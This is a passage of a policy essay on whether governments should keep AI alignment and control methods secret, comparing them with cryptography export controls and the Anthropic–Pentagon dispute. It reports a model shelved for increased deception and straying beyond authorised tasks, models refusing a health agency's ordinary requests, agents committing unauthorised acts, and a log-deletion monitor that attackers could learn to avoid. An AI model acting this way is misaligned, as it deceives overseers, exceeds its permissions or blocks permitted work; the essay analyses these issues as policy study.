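An officer with a finished method and suitable models could learn a good deal by testing each model with and without the method. The tests should cover the safety problem the method addresses, peak capability, and reliability on ordinary requests and long tasks. If only safety improves, as often happens with training to refuse harmful requests, the officer has a good reason to release the method. If reliability also improves, the officer has reason to ask what an army would do with the method. The same tests would expose a company that tried to pass off a capability method as safety work to avoid classification.

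Small differences would be much harder to judge. If a model answers about 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is 2.9 points, so a safety gain of 2 points beyond the trend could easily be due to chance. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 4,200 questions, or somewhat fewer if both runs used the same ones. The trend is also uncertain. If 10 points of capability usually brought 12 points of safety instead of 8, the method that added 5 points of capability and 6 of safety would have no gain beyond the trend.

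The officer also couldn't learn from the tests what someone else might build from the method, or what it would do in a much larger model. Officials would need to repeat the tests as models improved. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking benchmarks regularly because new training techniques can change how closely benchmark scores track capability.

These tools can't measure theoretical work, such as a proof about when an AI system would let its operators switch it off, because there is nothing for the officer to run. Ren and colleagues also left out transparency research, which includes much of interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. In both cases an officer would have to rely on arguments about how people might use the work, and Ren and colleagues found such arguments to be poor guides. For example, the plausible argument that resisting hostile inputs has little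 to do with general ability fits their results for jailbreaks but not for ANLI, an older benchmark of deliberately tricky sentences, which had a correlation of 81.5 per cent with capability.

The officer would therefore need a default decision for theory, which would settle nearly every case. Officials could wait until someone turned a theory into a method and then test the method, but a theory published in the meantime could no longer be kept secret. A test in early 2022 of Anthropic's work on induction heads would have found no capability gain, but by the end of that year the work had helped other researchers design the H3 language model.

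## Is a controllable AI system a better weapon?

An official who finds that a method makes a model more reliable still has to judge how much that reliability would help an army. People who think it would help a great deal argue that commanders will not field a system that acts unpredictably, so an army must be able to direct, limit and stop an AI system before using it, however capable the system is. On this view, if two countries have equally capable models, the one that learns to control its models first can field systems that its enemy cannot.

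If this is right, the military harm from sharing a method, *m*, could be large even if the method does not improve a model's best performance.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an AI agent manages fuel deliveries for an army division. At each step it has a 1 per cent chance of doing something nobody authorised, such as sending a convoy down a road its officers have closed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them cleanly is

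(1 − *e*)ⁿ

where *e* is the chance of an unauthorised act at each step. For 100 steps this comes to 37 per cent. If better training cuts *e* to 0.1 per cent, it comes to 90 per cent.

| Chance of an unauthorised act at each step | 10 steps completed cleanly | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the army give the agent jobs ten times as long at about the same risk, without making the model any more capable. But an army would run many agents. If fifty agents each take 100 steps, they take 5,000 in total, so even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, the army should expect about five unauthorised acts, and the chance of none is under 1 per cent.

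Real errors are correlated because copies of a model share the same weights. An input that confuses one copy may confuse all of them at once, and an enemy will look for such inputs. A low error rate in testing is therefore weaker evidence of control than it appears from the table.

Whether 37 per cent is good enough depends on the stakes. Let *B* be what the army gains, compared with giving the job to people, if the agent finishes cleanly, and let *C* be what it loses if the agent does something unauthorised. If *q* is the chance of a clean run, using the agent pays when

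*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

When *B* and *C* are equal, *q* has to exceed 50 per cent for an agent to be worth using. Over 100 steps, the better agent meets that threshold and the worse one does not. If a mistake could kill the army's own troops, *C* might be nine times *B*, and even the better agent would only just be worth using. If the army is losing and *B* is four times *C*, *q* only has to exceed 20 per cent, so the worse agent is worth using too.

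### What armies say they need

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons fit the claim that commanders insist on control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more instructions from the operator. Testers must show that it works against an enemy who adapts. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The department also adopted a principle in 2020 that its AI be "governable", which means that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

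These rules do not cover much of what a language model might do for an army. They exempt autonomous cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. An agent that breaks into an enemy's network is therefore exempt, and one that only helps plan a campaign probably is too. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added procedures and clarifications but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

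The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* explicitly links alignment research to defence. It notes that advanced AI is hard to use in defence because current models are unpredictable, and predicts that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the United States use AI more fully where lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

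That is close to an official statement of the control argument, and it covers interpretability, which has so far done little to make models more capable. But the passage contains no request for secrecy. The National Science Foundation mostly funds published university research, and the plan also includes inviting academics to test AI systems for weaknesses, including in "use control".

Within six months the Pentagon's leadership had put speed first. On 9 January the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), adopted an AI strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted the newest commercial models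 in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had praised the Action Plan, arguing that unpredictability is unacceptable in systems that guide defence. Hegseth was prepared to accept some unpredictability, which in the terms of the inequality means he judged *B* to be large compared with *C*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a later strategy covering warships and Marine units repeats his judgement and calls for language models and agents that keep working when an enemy jams communications.

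Chinese officials also describe control as a requirement. The Chinese government's December 2021 position paper on military AI urged countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can halt them at any time. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about whether commanders could trust AI systems. A diplomatic paper and journal articles are weak evidence of how the Chinese army would behave in a war, but they suggest that Chinese experts see the same problem and would have a use for a solution.

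### Where unreliability has held models back

American forces already use frontier models in war. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that people made the final decisions when the military used these tools in Iran.

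Keeping people in charge of the final decision lets an army use a system that nobody fully trusts, because an officer can discard a bad recommendation. Human review also gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive to an army. But the Pentagon may have kept people in charge for legal or political reasons, and officials have published little about how often the tools were wrong. We therefore can't tell from the Iran conflict how much more the military would have done with a more dependable model.

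A clearer, civilian case is OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. As the control argument predicts, OpenAI decided not to sell a model it had already built.

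A company can usually wait, though, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An army under attack might have used the model it had. The short gap also suggests that an advantage in control may not last long, at least when a developer can train a replacement quickly.

### Obedience and good values

A method can make a model obedient to its operator without giving it good values, or the reverse. A perfectly obedient model would plan an attack on a hospital if an officer ordered it to. A model with good values would refuse, but it might also refuse a lawful order that it had misjudged. Controllability includes only obedience, so a malicious owner can exploit it.

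The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence so far of which property a military wants in an AI system. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history of the dispute. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

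In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

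Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

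Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

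An appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different statute, ruling two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

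Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised. That would be a use of alignment methods, since a developer who can train a model to refuse some requests can also choose which military orders it will refuse. A general may learn of the restriction only after giving such an order. Supporters of the Pentagon made the same point about the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

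The Pentagon, then, wants a model that obeys the Pentagon, and it treats values chosen by a supplier as a possible defect. Hegseth's January strategy likewise requires models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Even a civilian agency can find a supplier's safeguards inconvenient. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help adapt the model to the agency's work.

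The dispute is imperfect evidence, because the officials' stated fears may not have been their real ones. Lin concluded that they mainly wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The Pentagon had also accepted the two restrictions for more than a year without calling them a security risk.

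An army that intends to obey the law also has some use for models with values. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a model that would carry out any order is a danger to its own side if a rogue officer or an enemy hacker gets access to it. Hegseth's strategy requires that uses be lawful but does not require models that can recognise an unlawful order.

For classification, this means *m* is largest for methods that keep an agent on its assigned task or make it accept correction from any operator, and much smaller for methods that teach it when to refuse. Publishing examples that teach a model to spare civilians would give an enemy little military help, though the same training procedure could also teach obedience.

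### Armies sometimes use weapons they cannot fully control

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army kept the Patriot in service because Iraq was firing missiles at its troops and it had no better way to stop them. The episode counts against the claim that commanders refuse to field systems that act unpredictably. So does Hegseth's readiness to accept imperfect alignment, although the right to use Claude in autonomous weapons does not imply a decision to do so.

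Control is still valuable to a commander who would use the system without it. If *B* is 4 units and *C* is 1 for the losing army, the less reliable agent, with its 37 per cent chance of a clean run, is worth 0.37 × 4 − 0.63 × 1, or about 0.85 units. The more reliable one, at 90 per cent, is worth 3.5. The army would field either agent, but it would get about four times as much from the more reliable one. A country that solves control first therefore gets more from its agents than a desperate enemy does, but it has a monopoly on using them only if its enemy is too cautious to field unreliable ones.

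The advantage also depends on how quickly the leader can use the method. If a rival will find it in three months and the leader takes a month to field it, the leader has two months in which only its own systems are dependable. If fielding takes a year, secrecy gives the leader no battlefield advantage. Hegseth's 30-day target would make a short lead more valuable if the Pentagon meets it, but it also leaves less time to check that the method works.

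### A controllable enemy system causes fewer accidents

If an enemy's AI agent disables a country's early-warning radar without orders, that country may take this for the start of a nuclear attack. The United States shared permissive action links to guard against a similar danger.

Suppose the enemy's agents take 5,000 steps and one unauthorised act in a thousand is serious enough to start or widen a war. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the agents commit about 50 unauthorised acts, and the chance that at least one is that serious is 4.9 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, they commit about five, and the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. Sharing the method that lowered the error rate would reduce the risk by 4.4 percentage points, a large *d* by the standards of most safety measures.

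But risk compensation could undo the gain. If the enemy responds by assigning its agents ten times as many steps, they commit about 50 unauthorised acts again, and the risk returns to 4.9 per cent. The enemy would also get ten times as much work from its agents, so *m* would rise while *d* fell to zero. A government gains the most safety from sharing a control method when the enemy responds with the smallest increase in its use of agents. A small increase is more likely with a method that only prevents rare disasters, such as an attack on a nuclear warning system, than with one that makes agents dependable at everything.

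### Much control comes from ordinary engineering

Most of the Pentagon's requirements for autonomous weapons don't concern how developers trained the model. Engineers can program a drone to turn back at a boundary or stop after 20 minutes. They can fit tamper-proof hardware, give operators a clear display and a switch, and test the whole system repeatedly. Armies have used such measures for decades. If an enemy already has them, publishing or withholding an alignment paper makes no difference.

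These measures can also substitute for alignment. An army with the 1 per cent agent could add a separate program that checks each proposed action against a list of permitted ones. If the program blocks nine in ten unauthorised acts, the effective rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an unauthorised act rises from 37 to 90 per cent, the same gain as from better training. An enemy that can build such a checker gains less from the alignment method, so *m* is smaller than it would appear from a comparison with an agent that has no checker.

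Ordinary engineering works best when somebody can specify in advance what the system must not do, such as cross a boundary on a map. An automated check cannot so easily determine whether a model's plan for moving three brigades uses an honest estimate of the available fuel or an invented figure. People can review such plans, but only as fast as they can read.

Jamming weakens ordinary controls further. A warship's crew can switch off an onboard computer, but nobody can send a stop command to a drone that has lost its link. A timer would still bring the drone down, and a boundary would still turn it back if its navigation worked. Within those limits, the drone's software alone would determine what it attacked. If an army wants to use general-purpose models in that role, alignment methods might give it control that ordinary engineering cannot, and a government at war would then have its best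 case for keeping those methods secret.

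## Cryptography as a precedent for classifying a defensive technique

Governments have tried before to keep a protective technique from their enemies. Until the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and both the US and British governments tried to control research on ciphers, the methods that make a message unreadable without the right key. Banks and armies want much the same thing from a cipher, and the same is true of an AI agent that follows instructions.

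### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key first, so an army had to deliver keys to every unit. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret paper that this was unnecessary. A recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. Ellis did not know how to build such a system, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could hear.

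Cocks's idea can be shown with small numbers. The recipient multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the secret power. Real keys use products of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factor them.

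GCHQ considered the system impractical on the computers of the time and did little with it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published Ellis's idea and Williamson's method, both of which they had discovered independently. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found nearly the same system as Cocks. Their version is now called RSA, after their initials. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then MIT had held the American patent on RSA for 14 years, and RSA was protecting purchases on the web.

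British secrecy therefore gave GCHQ a lead of between two and six years, which it hardly used. The Americans made the same discoveries without a leak, because the spread of computer networks had given them the same problem to solve. Companies that sell AI agents likewise have their own reasons to look for ways to keep those agents on task.

### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little experience of civilian rivals. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that discussing cryptography at an international meeting might break arms-export law. MIT temporarily held back copies of the RSA paper. Hellman went ahead with his talks that October. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he presented his students' results himself, because a student would have found it harder to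 fight a prosecution.

In April 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two civilian patent applications. One was for a device to encrypt computer data, designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was for a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio, which Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had built with their own money. The inventors faced up to two years in prison if they discussed their inventions. Davida's university protested and Nicolai went to the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

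The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education set up a group of academics and officials, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors could send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA asked for changes to only a few papers, and the practice faded as the field grew.

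Voluntary review can reveal which information is sensitive, and this would also be a problem for alignment research. If a reviewer asks an author to delete a paragraph, the author learns that the paragraph matters. This was less of a problem for the physicists who screened fission papers in 1940, because the authors and reviewers were colleagues who already agreed on what was dangerous.

Officials also misjudged what they could still keep secret. In early 1987 the government imposed a secrecy order on a method by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues for proving one's identity without revealing a password. The three had already described the method at conferences abroad, but the order required them to warn Americans who knew of it not to discuss it. The government soon withdrew that order too.

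### The Data Encryption Standard

The longest-lasting secret in this history concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government published. In 1973 and 1974 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data and commercial records. IBM submitted one, the NSA evaluated it and influenced the design, and it became DES in 1977.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the data with part of the key, then looks up the result in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The standard printed every number in the tables but did not explain why they were chosen. IBM had also accepted a 56-bit key, shorter than the one in its earlier cipher, after the NSA told it that 56 bits was enough. Many outsiders suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it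 could read messages encrypted with DES.

In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham, in Israel, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which easily broke several other ciphers but made surprisingly little headway against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had discovered the attack by 1974 and chosen the tables to resist it. The NSA already knew of the attack, and after discussions with the agency, IBM agreed to keep its design rules secret.

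#### How the attack works

Suppose a cipher adds a secret digit to each digit of a message and drops any tens. If the secret digit is 9, then 3 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 4. The results differ by 2, just as the original digits did. Adding the same key to two messages leaves the difference between them unchanged, so an attacker who chooses the messages knows what difference enters the table without knowing the key.

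The table is supposed to scramble the difference. If it turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 7 much more often than chance would, the attacker can follow that pattern from round to round. The attacker then guesses part of the last round's key and uses the guess to work backwards from many pairs of encrypted messages. The expected difference appears more often when the guess is right.

For each DES table, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference, and there are 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even spread would put two pairs on each. IBM's rule was that no more than eight of the 32 pairs could produce the same output difference. Because of this rule and others like it, the best pattern Biham and Shamir used survives two rounds only about once in 234 tries. Their attack on the full cipher needs it to survive six times in a row, and

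(1/234)⁶ ≈ 1/160,000,000,000,000

They estimated that an attacker would need the victim to encrypt about 140 trillion chosen blocks of data, more than a million gigabytes. If the tables were filled at random, they estimated that the attacker would need only roughly two million blocks.

#### Why the defence would have revealed the attack

IBM's rule limits how many pairs with the same input difference can share an output difference. The rule makes sense only if an attacker might track these differences, so a cryptographer who read it would probably have worked out the attack. Coppersmith wrote that the technique was powerful against many ciphers and that disclosure would have weakened the American advantage over other countries. The NSA was presumably using the technique or hoping to.

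The tables revealed much less. Anyone, including a Soviet engineer, could copy them and get the full protection, and cryptographers studied them for 13 years before Biham and Shamir published. The government had in effect shared the strengthened cipher and classified the reason it was strong, so a foreigner could use DES safely but could not use IBM's rule to design a new cipher.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead |
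|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| The RSA system | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | At least 16 years |

IBM and the NSA kept the technique secret for sixteen years, a long time for a secret shared by a company and a government agency. It helped that few civilians worked on breaking this kind of cipher in the 1970s and that IBM cooperated with the NSA. Neither condition holds for alignment research today, when several large companies are competing on the same problems.

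#### What the secrecy cost

Designers who did not know about the attack built ciphers that it could break. The Japanese telephone company NTT published one called FEAL in 1987 for use in cheap devices, and Biham and Shamir broke its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages. A weak foreign cipher may have been useful to the NSA, but American companies could have made the same mistake, and the agency could not warn them without explaining the attack.

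The government also lost trust. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but it published only a summary of its findings, and the suspicion lasted until the 1990s. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had secretly strengthened the design or weakened it. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA later promoted a random-number generator, standardised in 2006, that almost certainly contained a back door. The standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents pointed to the NSA's role.

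The insiders had not thought of every attack. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different one, linear cryptanalysis, which the DES tables resist less well. The next year he used it to break the cipher with about nine trillion known messages and 12 workstations running for 50 days. By then the short key was the bigger weakness, as Diffie and Hellman had warned in the 1970s. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another.

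### The munitions list and the Bernstein case

The Arms Export Control Act let the president decide what counted as a weapon for export purposes. As Mark and Scher explain, the resulting Munitions List covered cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Americans needed a licence to send such software abroad, and posting it on the internet counted as doing so.

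The rules had odd results. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing printed source code for several ciphers could leave the country freely, but that a disk with the same code could not. Foreigners could type the code in or scan it, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a version of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email. Prosecutors had already investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, after others spread the program overseas. They dropped the case in 1996, after three years, without charging him.

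Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that the rules let people export hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint, but not ciphers. His program Snuffle exposed this inconsistency by turning a hash function into a cipher with a few lines of extra code. When he asked in 1992 whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. He complained that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or present it at conferences, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication.

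A federal district court agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and a panel of appeals judges did too in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's victory binds no other court.

By then the government was already relaxing its export controls. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the Munitions List and gave the Commerce Department control over its export. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell strong encryption in most of the world after a single technical review, and publishers of open source code only had to notify the government. Court losses contributed to the change, as did pressure from software companies, which needed strong encryption for online shopping and were losing foreign sales to competitors who faced no such limits.

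### The later cost of export-grade encryption

For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption only if they weakened it. The usual limits were 40 bits for the key that scrambled the data and 512 bits for the RSA key that protected that key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser by trying possible keys on about 120 computers for eight days.

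Web servers had to work with both domestic and foreign browsers, so engineers built the weak settings into the standard software alongside the strong ones. When the rules changed in 2000, many people kept the weak settings because removing them might have cut off users with old browsers.

In 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that exploited the weak encryption left over from export controls. Someone sitting between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and because of a bug the browser accepts it, although it never asked for a weak key. The attacker then has to factor the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused one weak key until they were restarted, so factoring that key could expose a great deal of traffic. When researchers scanned the web,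 about 37 per cent of the sites with certificates that browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website, would still supply such a key.

Two months later, another group disclosed Logjam, which did the same to the method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found and Diffie and Hellman had published. Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites. Of the vulnerable servers, 82 per cent used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute each.

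The people at risk in 2015 included Americans with up-to-date phones, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken. An "export-grade" rule for alignment could cause the same problem. If a government required companies to remove their best protection against hijacking from agents sold abroad, developers would have to maintain a weak version alongside the strong one, and an attacker might find a way to switch a domestic customer to the weak one. Only keeping a research paper secret would not create this risk, because the risk comes from deliberately weakened products.

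### The findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the existing ciphers will not remove them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

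These findings show how to break other people's protection, and the researchers were not trying to make an AI system behave as intended. Within AI safety, the work is closest to the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, since the companies were measuring what their models could do.

Neither company has named the affected ciphers. The findings do not apply to the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA (2026) had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to such ciphers. Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, who said the internet company had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common public-key method, could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The technical chief of Britain's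 National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Reports of what officials asked for are less certain. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

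Reuters' anonymous sources went further, saying that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The NSA was also reportedly considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant results. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Binding rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s.

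The agency responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, saying on a podcast that it was up to the government to decide who sees such work.

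Critics mostly accept withholding the details but object to stopping the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, welcomes careful disclosure when defenders need time, but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) adds that ciphers owe much of their strength to decades of public attempts to break them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers commonly made this argument long before that. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave Americans and their government more exposed.

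The companies' own account supports her point about adversaries, since two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months. The public warning may also have helped rival laboratories abroad, which now know that weaknesses exist, and Prince's advice suggests where to look. But officials could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without telling them that something was wrong with it.

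Withholding the methods makes most sense as a way to gain time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their original schedules. If the methods stay secret until then, secrecy will have protected both companies, even if someone else finds the weaknesses a month later. It will not protect slower organisations, or old messages that a spy agency has recorded in the hope of reading them one day.

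### How far the analogy holds

Explaining some safety work can help attackers, as publishing the DES design rule would have. A laboratory that trains a model to resist a new trick for getting past its safeguards cannot fully explain the training without describing the trick, which may still work on every other company's models. An attacker who reads a paper on a monitor that catches misbehaving agents by watching for deleted log files will know not to delete them.

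The solution that worked for DES is harder to apply to AI models. The National Bureau of Standards could publish the cipher's eight tables without giving readers anything beyond a good cipher, but a developer that releases the weights of a hardened model also releases all the model's other abilities. The developer can sell access to the model instead, but that protects only its own customers.

Most alignment methods do not reveal a flaw. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed how to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, and nobody could have used that method to attack someone else's robot. The argument for keeping such methods secret has to be based on what an enemy would gain by using them, and the DES case does not support that argument.

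Public testing helps in both fields, but it gives stronger evidence about a cipher than about an AI model. Cryptographers can define exactly what counts as breaking DES, and 20 years of failed attempts to break a cipher justify some confidence in it. A model that is honest in every public test might still lie in a situation nobody thought to test, and developers replace models long before 20 years have passed.

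Cryptography and alignment differ most in how an enemy's use of a technique affects its opponents. If an enemy's army adopts a better cipher, its opponents can no longer read its orders and gain nothing. But a better way to keep the army's AI agents within their limits may also make its opponents safer from an agent that acts without orders. In the sharing formula, *d* is roughly zero for a cipher and may be well above zero for an alignment method.

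By that formula, *d* × *L* > *m*, a government should never let an enemy have a good cipher. Yet the United States ended up letting almost everyone have one. One reason is that the formula counts only what the enemy does with the method. Publication also helps a country's own banks, hospitals and companies, and by the 1990s that benefit was enormous. Calling it *b*, publication pays when

*d* × *L* + *b* > *m*

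For a cipher, *b* alone has to outweigh *m*. In the earlier example of a method that cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, *d* × *L* was 20 and *m* was 40 in wartime, so the government should have kept the method from its enemy. If publication would also bring benefits at home (*b*) of 25, the total is 45, which exceeds *m*, and publishing is worthwhile even during the war.

But a government may be able to get much of *b* from an alignment method without publishing it. Encryption is useful only if both ends of a conversation have it, so millions of strangers need the same cipher to shop online. A few companies train the most capable AI models, so officials could brief their engineers in secret, though universities and smaller developers would not get the method. The failure of encryption controls is therefore weaker evidence against classifying alignment methods than it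 first appears.

Wartime experience with cryptography comes mainly from breaking ciphers. Britain read much of the German traffic encrypted on Enigma machines during the Second World War, and kept this secret because Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had found out. Unlike an attack on a cipher, which may become worthless as soon as the enemy learns of it, an alignment method keeps working for its owner after a leak. The owner loses only exclusive use of the method, so a leak does less harm and the case for the extreme precautions that protected the Enigma secret is weaker.

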